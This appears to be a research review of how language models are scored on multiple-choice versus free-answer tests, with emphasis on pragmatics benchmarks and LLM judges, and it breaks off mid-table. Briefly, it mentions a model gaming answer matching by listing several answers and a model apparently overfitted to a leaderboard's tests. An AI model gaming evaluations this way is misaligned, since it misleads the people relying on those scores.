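Here *q* is the question, the *w*s are the option's tokens, and *n* is the number of tokens. Some researchers divide by the number of characters or bytes instead.

These methods can select different options. Suppose the model has to complete "Your friend wants..." in the chilly room question, and each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

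| Option | Probability of the whole option | Average per word (geometric) | Probability without the question | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to tell you the temperature | 1.02% | 0.40 | 0.10% | **10.2** |
| you to close the window or turn up the heating | 0.098% | **0.50** | 0.02% | 4.9 |
| a cold drink | **2.70%** | 0.30 | 1.80% | 1.5 |
| to praise the room | 0.16% | 0.20 | 0.08% | 2.0 |

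Without a correction, the program selects the cold drink, mainly because it is the shortest option. With a correction for length, it selects the window, which is the right answer. With a correction for how common each phrase is in general, it selects the temperature. The model is the same in all three cases, and the selection might change again if the prompt listed the options with letters.

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, found such differences on real pragmatics questions about irony, indirect speech, metaphor and four other areas. Scoring the answer letters worked best for three of their four models, all now long out of date. The fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, did slightly better when it wrote free answers, which the researchers marked by hand.

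The scoring method can also change which model looks best. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian models with both cloze scoring and answer letters. The two rankings disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs of models (a Kendall correlation of −0.6). The setups also differed in how they combined and scaled the scores, so the reversal isn't due to letters alone. The models were also early in development, and Qian and colleagues found that cloze scoring gives a clearer signal for small models, while letters become more competitive as models grow.

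### Letters and the order of the options

A model given lettered options has to match its answer to a letter, and some models favour certain letters or positions. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested this on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of 57 academic and professional subjects. They rotated the options so that each appeared in every position, and counted how often a model failed to choose the same text every time.

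| Model | Accuracy | Questions on which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% |

More accurate models generally change their choices less when the options are reordered. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the share of questions on which the choice changed, across 41 models and 12 benchmarks. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that changes its choice must be wrong in at least one of the orders. With four options and 90% average accuracy, the choice can change on at most 40% of questions. But the relationship also held where this limit had no effect, and models changed their choices most when their two leading options were close in probability, so the changes are partly a sign of uncertainty.

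Making a model's choices more stable doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini write an answer before seeing the options, then used a model to match that answer to one of them. The share of choices that changed fell by 7.6 percentage points, but accuracy stayed almost the same. Ok and colleagues combined each order of the options with its reverse. This removed about a third of the changes, partly because the model chose the same wrong option each time.

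Another remedy is to remove the letters. *ABCD* (2026) puts a dash in front of every option, has the model write out its chosen answer in full, and uses a second program to find the option closest in meaning. This prevents a preference for the letter A, but the order of the options could still affect the model's choice.

### Clues and elimination

A model can sometimes pick the right option without being able to produce the answer itself. In the chilly room example, it could rule out the cold drink and the praise for the room as unlikely, then guess between the remaining two.

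The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options | 10% | 41% |
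| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |

In one biology question, the correct option lists six parts of a cell and every other option lists three. In a chemistry question, the correct option is "0" and all the others have a unit. These results show that the clues exist, but not that models use them in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the options.

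Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone may still leave many that a later model can answer that way. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter such questions out of a set of 11,990 from Ukraine's examination for judges. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

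GPT-5.6 was unusual, because 14 of 18 models were within about three points of chance after Ovcharov corrected for their preferences for certain answer positions. Picking out the one option that states a real legal rule takes legal knowledge, so GPT-5.6's score doesn't mean that it knows no law. But the test is supposed to measure whether a model can apply the right rule to the question, and GPT-5.6 could answer many items correctly without the question. A second legal benchmark, LEXam, didn't give away answers this way because its options are phrases like "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question.

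Options in pragmatics tests are usually full statements, so they could reveal the answer in the same way. *VakyArth* (2026), a test in Indian languages, deliberately includes wrong options that give an utterance's literal meaning. These catch a model that takes everything literally, but a model could do well by avoiding the literal option. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a test in Slovene, includes some utterances that are meant literally, which makes that strategy less useful.

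Raman and colleagues measured how much models gain from seeing the options. If a model answers a share $A_{\text{free}}$ of questions correctly without options, and guesses the rest when it gets *k* options, its multiple-choice accuracy should be $A_{\text{free}} + (1 - A_{\text{free}})/k$. Anything above that is what they call exploitation:

$$E = A_{\text{choice}} - \left( A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{free}}}{k} \right)$$

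A model that gets 60% right without options should get 70% with four of them. If it gets 80%, then *E* is 10 points.

One study tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, maths and reasoning. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored considerably higher on multiple choice than their free answers would predict. When models had to reason before seeing the options, multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to free-answer accuracy. Replacing one option with "none of the above", which was sometimes correct, also reduced the advantage, because a model could no longer assume that one of the specific answers was right. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce it.

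Answer options can also lower a score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed them from a test of whether models can track what characters believe. The reasoning models scored substantially higher without them, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning models had been looking for ways to justify the options instead of working through the story. We therefore can't convert a multiple-choice score into a free-answer score by subtracting a fixed amount for guessing.

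### Comparing free answers with a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose keeping the questions and removing the options. In their method, answer matching, a model writes its own answer, and a judge compares it with a reference answer, the option the original test marked as correct. The judge is told to check only whether the two match, not whether the answer is right. An answer may be more specific than the reference, such as "Labrador" for "dog", but must include everything in the reference. Numbers must be within 1%.

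To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of the researchers graded about 800 answers from each benchmark, often using web searches and calculators. They also marked whether each question was clear without its options and had only one correct answer. The main results cover the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that passed both checks.

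On both benchmarks, the best judges given a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple-choice results agreed least with the human grades. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers.

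The researchers ran a similar comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check exactly. The table shows how well each method's results matched the program's grading of Qwen2.5-7B's free-form answers. Scott's pi is like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the average of the rates at which the two graders mark answers correct.

| Method | Scott's pi |
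|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, accepting or rejecting each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

The low figures for multiple choice reflect differences between separate attempts at a question, not grading errors. The three judges graded the same written answers as the program, whereas each multiple-choice result came from a new attempt. A second free answer might sometimes have differed from the first too. But random differences would go in both directions about equally often, and 85% of the errors under ordinary multiple choice were questions the model got right only when it had options.

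The human grades on the other two benchmarks have a different weakness. The graders weren't experts in every subject, so they compared each answer with the reference, as the judge did. If a reference was wrong, the humans and the judge would probably have made the same mistake. The study therefore shows that a model can do this comparison about as well as a person, but not that it can tell whether an answer is correct.

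Changing the format also changed the rankings of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues compared. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they wrote their own answers. Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose had more training for conversation. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best models scored about 60%, so the test was harder than it had seemed from the multiple-choice scores. Using another recent model as the judge made little difference to the rankings.

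*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, later found similar results for the matching step. People checked 600 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions about whether an answer matched the reference. Agreement between the judge and people was 0.88 to 0.98, depending on which model wrote the answers, compared with 0.91 to 0.99 between people. Half the examples came from multiple-choice questions, whose answers are probably easier to match.

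### When there is more than one good answer

Answer matching needs questions with essentially one correct answer, although the wording can vary. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of their questions because they didn't meet this requirement, and a larger share of the remaining questions came from science and maths. The number of questions from law, psychology and history fell significantly.

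Many social questions would fail the same check because they have many good answers. One example is "What would you say to a friend who has lost a job?" A longer list of references would help, but nobody could list every good reply. Researchers then have to use a judge without a fixed answer, with the weaknesses that judges show on empathy and politeness. A judge could still compare a model's answer with a reference for a question like "What did your friend mean by 'It's chilly in here'?", which has roughly one answer in context.

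A model might also exploit the matching rules by giving several answers at once, because the judge's instructions allow additional answers as long as the response includes the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues did not test what happens when a model deliberately writes vague or multiple answers. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model that scores high only on answer matching would attract suspicion.

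### Judging an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice tests of pragmatics ask a model to recognise a good interpretation, which may not be the same skill as writing a good reply. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models in both roles on the same items. As a "listener", a model judged whether a piece of language was appropriate. As a "speaker", it had to produce the appropriate language itself. There were three tasks:

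- **False presuppositions.** The speaker answers a question that assumes something untrue, as "How old is the current king of France?" does, and should challenge the assumption. The listener labels whether an answer accepted the assumption, rejected it or was unclear. This task covered only three models.
- **Antipresuppositions.** The speaker completes a German sentence with one of two words, such as "the" or "a". The weaker word can mislead, as "a sun" does by suggesting there are several. The listener judges whether a completed sentence is appropriate.
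- **Deductive reasoning.** The speaker supplies a missing colour so that a conclusion follows from some statements. The listener decides whether a finished conclusion follows.

The second task gives the fairest comparison, because judging and producing both require choosing between two options. Ten of the 14 models were better at judging than producing. The table shows six models whose replies the scoring program could nearly always parse.

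| Model | Correct as listener | Correct as speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |

The two newest models had the opposite pattern. They always chose the right word themselves but misjudged some of the finished sentences.

On false presuppositions, Llama 3.1 8B as a speaker challenged the untrue assumption in 16% of cases in one dataset and 21% in the other, but as a listener it labelled 44% and 43% of answers correctly. GPT-4o was about equally good in both roles on the first dataset (84% as speaker and 78% as listener), and better as a listener on the second (63% against 38%). Guessing could explain part of some of these gaps, because random guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time. Mistral-7B scored about that as a listener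 on the first dataset.

The deductive reasoning results are even weaker evidence of good judgement. Six models did better as listeners, six did better as speakers and two scored the same in both roles. GPT-5 was always right as a listener, but no other model scored above 56%, and guessing true or false gives about 50%. Llama's scores of 51% as a listener and 3% as a speaker therefore don't show that it could recognise valid conclusions. Format problems also distorted some scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a listener because the program could read only 5% of its verdicts.

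Sieker and Zarrieß next asked whether a model that judges an item correctly is more likely to produce the right answer on that item, and found an inconsistent link. On the second set of false presuppositions, GPT-4o challenged 61% of the assumptions in items it had judged correctly and 5% in items it had misjudged. Mistral-7B challenged about 10% in both cases.

On antipresuppositions, most models were less likely to produce the right word for items they judged correctly than for items they misjudged. GPT-4o produced it for 64% of the items it judged correctly and for all of those it misjudged. This is probably because many models tend to write "a" whatever the context. They therefore get the items that need "a" right, even though they sometimes fail to notice an inappropriate "the" in someone else's sentence. When a sentence needs "the", they easily notice if someone else has written "a",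 but they write "a" themselves.

This is good evidence that picking the right interpretation doesn't guarantee a good reply, at least for the older and smaller models. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, because two of the three speaker tasks asked for a single word. A model that makes mistakes in its own answers may still judge well, but GPT-5's results show that a model can produce the right word every time and still misjudge other people's sentences.

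### The same Korean questions in both formats

Park, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language*, compared the two formats using fuller free answers. They wrote 120 short scenes in which a speaker implies something. In one, Cheol-su is practising the violin and Yeong-hee remarks, "My dog plays it better." The multiple-choice version offers the intended meaning (he plays terribly), the literal one (her dog is the better violinist), a misreading (his playing would move even a dog) and an irrelevant statement about a cat. In the open version, the model explains the remark in its own words. Three experts rated each explanation from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

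| Model | Multiple choice | Free answers, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 85.7 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 67.5 | 81.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 59.7 | 71.3 |
| LDCC-Solar | 49.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.0 | 60.8 |

These models are now outdated, but few studies have used the same pragmatic questions in both formats. The rankings differ only at the bottom, where GPT-3.5 and LDCC-Solar swap places, reversing one of the ten pairs among the five models. The gaps between scores changed more. For example, GPT-4's lead over HyperCLOVA X shrank from 13.6 points to 4.1. However, the two columns aren't on the same scale, because experts could give partial credit while multiple-choice answers were marked only right or wrong.

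A difference in scale explains less about which questions were hard. Park and colleagues sorted the scenes by four principles of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice: say enough (quantity), be truthful (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). Speakers often imply something by visibly breaking one of them. Averaged over the five models, the scores were:

| Principle | Multiple choice | Free answers |
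|---|---|---|
| Quality | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Quantity | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| Manner | 53.8 | 66.8 |
| Relation | 49.8 | 77.9 |

Relation, the category that tests relevance, was the hardest when models chose from options and the easiest when they wrote their own answers. Park and colleagues think the literal options explain the difference. In the violin question, which belongs to quality, the literal option is absurd, so a model can eliminate it without understanding the insult. In questions about relevance, the literal meaning is often true but beside the point, which makes it harder to rule out. GPT-3.5 chose the literal option 53.6% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time. When the five models wrote their own answers, purely literal readings were not the most common error.

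When Park and colleagues asked LDCC-Solar questions without answer options, it sometimes wrote its own options and picked one. They suspect its developers had tuned it too closely to the multiple-choice tests on a Korean leaderboard, which could also explain why it beat GPT-3.5 only when the questions came with options.

### Why researchers still use multiple choice

The main advantage of multiple-choice scoring is that it doesn't rely on a judge that might be lenient, prefer bold text or give every answer full marks. A test can also include thousands of questions, and researchers can repeat it years later without access to a particular judge. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) adds that scoring by probability works even on models that haven't yet learned to follow instructions, which makes it useful during training.

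Multiple-choice answers are cheap to mark, but a multiple-choice test can cost more overall than answer matching with an inexpensive judge. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer responses when they were given options, often solving the problem first and then reconsidering when their answer wasn't listed.

In pragmatics, fixed options also let researchers change one detail of the context and see whether the model's interpretation changes with it. *DRInQ* (2026), a test of implied meaning in conversation, takes this approach but describes its format as "a controlled proxy rather than a direct measure" of how a model would respond, and acknowledges that a fixed list may leave out other reasonable interpretations. Some researchers argue that open-ended scoring fits human judgement better for pragmatics.

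*DRInQ* treats its test as a minimum that models should pass before anyone examines their free answers. That is a reasonable way to find models that can't recognise an implied meaning even when it is one of the options. It works less well if the options cause the failure, as they may have for GPT-3.5 in Korean. Closed models had perfect scores on some of the Slovene tasks in 2025, so those tasks can no longer show which of those models understands implied meaning best.

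## Do judged answers track human rankings better than multiple choice in pragmatics?

Experts rated the free answers in the Korean study, so it couldn't show whether an automated judge would have agreed with them. In *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) concluded that a judge's scores for free answers to pragmatic questions matched human rankings better than multiple-choice accuracy did. Their models and judge are long out of date, but no later study appears to have repeated the comparison directly, so the claim still rests mainly on their data.

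The chilly room remark is one of Wu and colleagues' examples. In another, Llama 2 13B picks the correct explanation of a character's remark from a list but misses the point when it explains the remark in its own words. They also argue that the option marked as correct may not be the best possible answer.

### Three models and two kinds of fine-tuning

The questions came from four existing collections.

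| Collection | What it tests | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | Everyday social norms | 33,410 | 2,224 |
| PUB | Implied meaning, presuppositions, and words such as "here" that depend on context | 18,627 | Not used |
| LUDWIG | Implied meaning | Not used | 718 |
| PragMega | Deceit, indirect speech, irony, broken conversational principles, metaphor and humour | Not used | 130 |

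Wu and colleagues left out PUB's test questions because they depended too heavily on the answer options.

They started with three models that could already follow instructions: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 2 13B Chat and Pythia 6.9B Tulu. They then trained copies of each on either Social IQa or PUB, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give the correct option's text a higher probability. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs that contain the correct option and one of the others. The version they used, called direct preference optimisation, minimises this quantity:

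$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p_0(\text{correct})} - \beta \log \frac{p(\text{other})}{p_0(\text{other})}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is an answer's probability under the model in training, $p_0$ is its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ was 0.1. Before training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correct option and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss therefore falls as the gap between the two options widens, whereas supervised fine-tuning ignores the other option. Wu and colleagues expected training with this loss to suit social questions, where a rejected option is often less fitting but not strictly wrong.

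### A score with a correction for length

Each model then answered the test questions in its own words. GPT-4 read the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, which was the text of the correct option. It scored both answers from 1 to 10, considering social understanding, appropriateness, insight and completeness. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averaged the scores.

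GPT-4 sometimes scored a model's answer above the reference answer. One question asks how Austin would feel after a bad sunburn made him stay inside. GPT-4 gave the reference, "Burned", a 4, and gave a trained model's answer, that he would be sad to miss the sun, a 5.5. On other questions, GPT-4 scored the reference far higher. In one joke, a woman asks for her ashes to be scattered at the local mall so that her daughter will visit twice a week. GPT-4 gave this reference punchline a 9 and a model's long, rambling alternative a 4.

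To stop models from gaining points by writing more, the researchers adjusted the scores for length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had used a regression to correct a judge's preference for long answers, but their method needed existing win rates, which Wu and colleagues didn't have. They used a simpler formula, the length-normalised relative score:

$$\text{LNRS} = \frac{\bar{J}_{\text{model}}}{\bar{J}_{\text{reference}}} \cdot \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{L}_{\text{reference}} - \bar{L}_{\text{model}}}{\tau}\right)$$

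$\bar{J}$ is the judge's average score, $\bar{L}$ is the average length in tokens, and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much length matters. Suppose a model averages 7.2, the references average 8.0, the model's answers are 40 tokens longer on average, and the temperature is 100. The score is then 0.9 × σ(−0.4), or about 0.36.

A model that matches the references in both quality and length scores 0.5, not 1, because σ(0) is 0.5. But these examples, which use the same assumed temperature, show that a score of 0.5 doesn't always mean equal quality.

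| Judge's average for the model | Average for the references | Model's answers | LNRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 8.0 | Same length | 0.50 |
| 7.2 | 8.0 | Same length | 0.45 |
| 8.0 | 8.0 | 40 tokens longer | 0.40 |
| 7.2 | 8.0 | 40 tokens longer | 0.36 |
| 7.2 | 8.0 | 40 tokens shorter | 0.54 |

The temperature can also change which of two models ranks higher. In the table, a model that averages 7.2 with answers as long as the references beats one that averages 8.0 with longer answers, by 0.45 to 0.40. At a temperature of 1,000, the second model would win by 0.49 to 0.45. The paper doesn't report the temperature it used, so readers can't tell how much the length of a model's answers affected its score.

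### What the volunteers preferred

Wu and colleagues had 12 volunteers rank answers to 192 sampled questions. Each question had four answers in random order: the reference, one from the original model, and one from each of its two fine-tuned versions. The best answer got 4 points and the worst got 1. The table shows the average points.

| Base model | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reference |
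|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.75 | 2.11 | 2.81 | 2.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.44 | 2.05 | 2.81 | 2.72 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.33 | 2.19 | 2.66 | 2.83 |

These averages are comparable only within a row, because nobody ranked answers from different base models against each other. The two scores of 2.81, for example, don't mean that the two Llama models wrote equally good answers.

The table appears to cover 64 questions for each base model. If people had ranked the answers at random, the difference between two averages in the same row would have a standard error of about 0.23. Preference optimisation beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.70, 0.76 and 0.47, all at least two standard errors. Its lead over the original models was much less certain, at 0.06, 0.37 and 0.33. Across all 192 questions, that lead averaged 0.25 with a standard error of 0.13, which is borderline. The evidence that supervised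 fine-tuning made answers worse is stronger, with an average drop of 0.39.

For Llama 2 7B, people ranked the reference answer below the original model's answer, though 64 questions are too few to be sure of the difference. This fits the argument that the option marked correct may not be the best answer. The multiple-choice questions could still be sound, because the correct option only has to be better than the other options.

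The 12 volunteers each ranked the answers to 16 questions. That makes 192 rankings for 192 questions, so each question had only one rater, and we can't tell how often two people would have ranked the same answers the same way.

### Where multiple choice disagreed with people

The multiple-choice scores came from cloze scoring with a correction for length. Other scoring methods can select different options for the same model. Three base models, two training sets and three test sets allow 18 comparisons between preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation did better in nearly all of them, whether assessed by multiple choice, the judge or people.

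The main conflict that Wu and colleagues describe between multiple-choice results and human preferences involves Llama 2 13B on PragMega. Supervised fine-tuning gave this model higher multiple-choice accuracy than preference optimisation did, but people preferred the answers from preference optimisation by 2.81 to 2.05. The judge also differed from people when it scored supervised fine-tuning marginally higher for one version of Pythia on LUDWIG. People preferred preference optimisation for Pythia by 2.66 to 2.19.

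The conflict on PragMega is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human averages aren't specific to PragMega, which supplied only 130 of the 3,072 test questions. If the researchers sampled evenly from all the questions, fewer than three of the 64 for Llama 2 13B would have come from PragMega. If they sampled the three collections equally, about 21 would have. People's overall preference could differ from their preference on PragMega, just as multiple-choice accuracy differed between collections. A small difference in accuracy between the two versions could also be noise, because with 130 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

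A better reason to distrust multiple-choice accuracy in this experiment is that both kinds of fine-tuning directly change the probabilities of answer options, which cloze scoring measures. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of correct options, and preference optimisation raises it relative to that of the other options. Either could therefore improve multiple-choice accuracy on similar questions without improving what the model writes. The judge's scores and the human rankings both showed that supervised fine-tuning made the model's written answers worse.

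Most of the test questions came from Social IQa, where multiple-choice accuracy may be a poor guide to human preferences anyway. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) found little or no correlation between Social IQa scores and human ratings of four Llama 2 chat models.

### How much of the claim survives?

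Wu and colleagues write that the judge's scores correlate better with human preferences than multiple-choice results do, but they don't report a correlation coefficient for either method. Their evidence is that the judge's scores and the human averages follow a similar pattern. They could have tested the claim on individual questions by checking, for each pair of answers a volunteer ranked, whether the judge's scores matched the volunteer's order and whether the multiple-choice results did.

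Matching the human averages is weak evidence that a measure tracks human rankings. In all three rows, people ranked the preference-optimised model first, the original model second and the supervised fine-tuned model last. A measure that always produced this order would match the whole table, and a random order would match any one row one time in six. The rows also aren't independent, because the same data and training methods produced the fine-tuned models in each. A method that correctly ranks versions of one small model may still fail to rank unrelated models.

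The judge and the volunteers also worked from very similar instructions. Both had to consider appropriateness, social understanding and insight, and the judge's prompt added only completeness. Similar instructions are the right setup for a judge meant to replace human raters, but they give it an advantage over multiple choice, which ignores the model's written answer. The result is therefore better evidence about which method measures the quality of written answers than about which one measures understanding.

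The judge's prompt labelled the reference as the "gold answer", while the volunteers saw four unlabelled answers. Swapping the order doesn't remove this difference, because the label moves with the answer. GPT-4 may have scored the references too high, or favoured answers that resembled them, despite an instruction not to follow the reference strictly.

These biases probably don't explain why the judge favoured preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate reference answers, so a judge that rewarded resemblance to the reference should have favoured supervised fine-tuning. The length correction should have helped supervised fine-tuning too, because many references were short and Wu and colleagues found that preference optimisation could make answers wordy.

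People preferred answers from models trained with preference optimisation to those from models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and the judge's scores ranked the two methods the same way. Multiple-choice accuracy was usually higher for preference optimisation too, but in at least one case it was higher for supervised fine-tuning. The study doesn't show that judged answers generally rank models more accurately than multiple choice does.

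### Picking a meaning and replying to it

Other evidence more strongly supports the idea that the two formats test different abilities. In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) had five models reply to indirect speech, irony, metaphor and remarks that break conversational principles. Two were the Llama 2 models that Wu and colleagues used, and the stories came from the same research materials as PragMega.

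In their method, GPT-4 decides which of two reference replies the model's reply is closer to, rather than giving it a general score. GPT-4 also writes the references, one replying to a speaker who states the intended meaning plainly and the other to a speaker who means the remark literally. For example, if Kelly says she plans to read a million books this summer, "That sounds like a great plan" fits what she means, while "That's quite an ambitious reading list" treats the million as a real number.

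On average, the models' replies were closer to the intended meaning only 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On remarks that broke conversational principles, the models scored higher than this when picking the intended meaning from a list, but their replies scored below chance. When the researchers told Mistral 7B what the speaker meant and what kind of language it was, its score rose to only 75%, so recognising the meaning wasn't the only difficulty.

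The scores below chance may partly reflect the method. In one story, someone discussing a bad date remarks on the pleasant weather to change the subject. A tactful listener might go along and talk about the weather, but that reply would probably be closer to the literal reference answer than to the one that acknowledges the wish to change the subject.

Yerukola and colleagues also measured how well people agreed with each other, which the 192-question study couldn't do. Nine students checked whether Mistral's replies reflected the speaker's intention. Pairs of students agreed 80% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.60), and GPT-4 agreed with individual students 77% of the time (alpha 0.54), almost as often as the students agreed with each other. That supports using a judge for this fairly narrow question, but the check covered only one model's replies, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4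 would have ranked the five models as people would.

*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) repeats the argument that a model may pick the right option but still fail to write a good response itself. That is a good reason to look at free answers, but multiple-choice scores could still rank models well if the models that pick better also tend to write better. In the Korean study, only one pair of models changed order between the two formats, so even a perfect judge could have ranked the models only slightly better than multiple choice did.

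### Newer judges on pragmatic answers

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later work and tests 22 newer models. Each of its 1,300 items has two replies that say much the same thing in different ways. In one item, the question is "Are you going to the gym?" One colleague admits to having been lazy lately, and another jokes, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Each tested model explains what one speaker intended and why someone might prefer that reply to the other. GPT-4.1 then either scores the explanation from 1 to 10 against a reference that people had checked, or compares explanations from two models.

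The models were taken after each of three training stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation. Two trained annotators rated 50 explanations from each stage and 50 pairs for each comparison between stages, then settled their disagreements.

| Training stage | Judge's scores and people's (Spearman) | Stages compared | Judge's choices and people's (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
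| Text prediction only | 0.85 | Text prediction and supervised fine-tuning | 0.56 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.85 | Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation | 0.73 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.65 | Preference optimisation and text prediction | 0.67 |

The correlation was lowest for the final stage, where average scores were generally 8 or more. These high scores may have left fewer clear differences for the judge to detect, as with the nearly perfect scores for patient support in Japanese. The agreed human ratings are easier to match than one annotator's, so the table doesn't show that the judge was as good as another person.

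For each of the six models with versions from all three stages, GPT-4.1 preferred the preference-optimised version's explanations to the supervised fine-tuned version's in 55% to 92% of comparisons. This resembles the 2024 result, but the training was different. Wu and colleagues trained chat models on the correct answers to pragmatics questions, while these models had general training in following instructions and matching preferences. That difference may also explain why supervised fine-tuning usually helped here. For five of the six models, the fine-tuned version won 61% to 74% of comparisons with the version from the earlier stage.

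Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the judge or multiple choice better matched people's ranking of the models. In their results, though, two formats ranked two of the models differently. Before either model was fine-tuned, the judge gave Qwen3 1.7B an average score of 6.48 and OLMo 2 7B 6.13. On a separate yes-or-no test of implied meaning, OLMo scored higher, with 71.7% to Qwen's 67.3%. The two tests used different questions, and nobody collected human ratings that could show which order was right.

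Agreement can be much lower when a judge compares social replies without a reference. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play characters in everyday situations, such as a successful founder meeting a former colleague whose job is at risk. The models wrote the character's thoughts and a reply. Trained annotators compared pairs of responses and picked the better one or marked them "both good" or "both poor". The researchers tested four newer judges and individual human annotators on 152 comparisons that three experts had labelled.

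| Rater | Same label as the experts |
|---|---|
| One human annotator | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 42.8% |

Random choices among four labels would match 25% of the time. The standard error is about four percentage points, so the differences among the four judges could be noise, but the gap between them and people is far too large to be. Some mismatches may involve ties, for example when the experts labelled two responses "both good" and a judge chose one. Unlike the judges, the annotators had also trained for the task.

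Newer judges may not have solved the problem. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 between Claude Opus 4.5 and people on the intention and style of conversational replies, even after extensive work on the prompt. Both studies measured agreement on individual responses, and a judge with low agreement at that level can still rank models well. Researchers could test this using Social Arena's human ranking of 15 models. They would rank the same models with a judge and with a multiple-choice test of pragmatics, then compare each ranking with the human one.

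## Which scores predict the chatbots people prefer?

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) made this kind of comparison for general chat. Ten AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each had up to six days to train one chatbot without human help. All ten chatbots started from the same NVIDIA base model, which predicts text but hasn't learned to hold a conversation.

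The researchers scored the chatbots on 20 benchmarks. They also ran a voting site like Arena's for four days, at a language-model conference in San Francisco and online. Visitors wrote their own questions or drew one from a bank. After checks for careless voting, 1,291 votes remained. The researchers then left out conversations in which the chatbots could search the web, and based the ratings on the other 795 votes.

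For six of the benchmarks, the table shows how closely each one's ranking of the ten chatbots matched people's ranking (Spearman correlation). The intervals in the last column are approximate.

| Benchmark | Task | Marking | Correlation | 95% interval |
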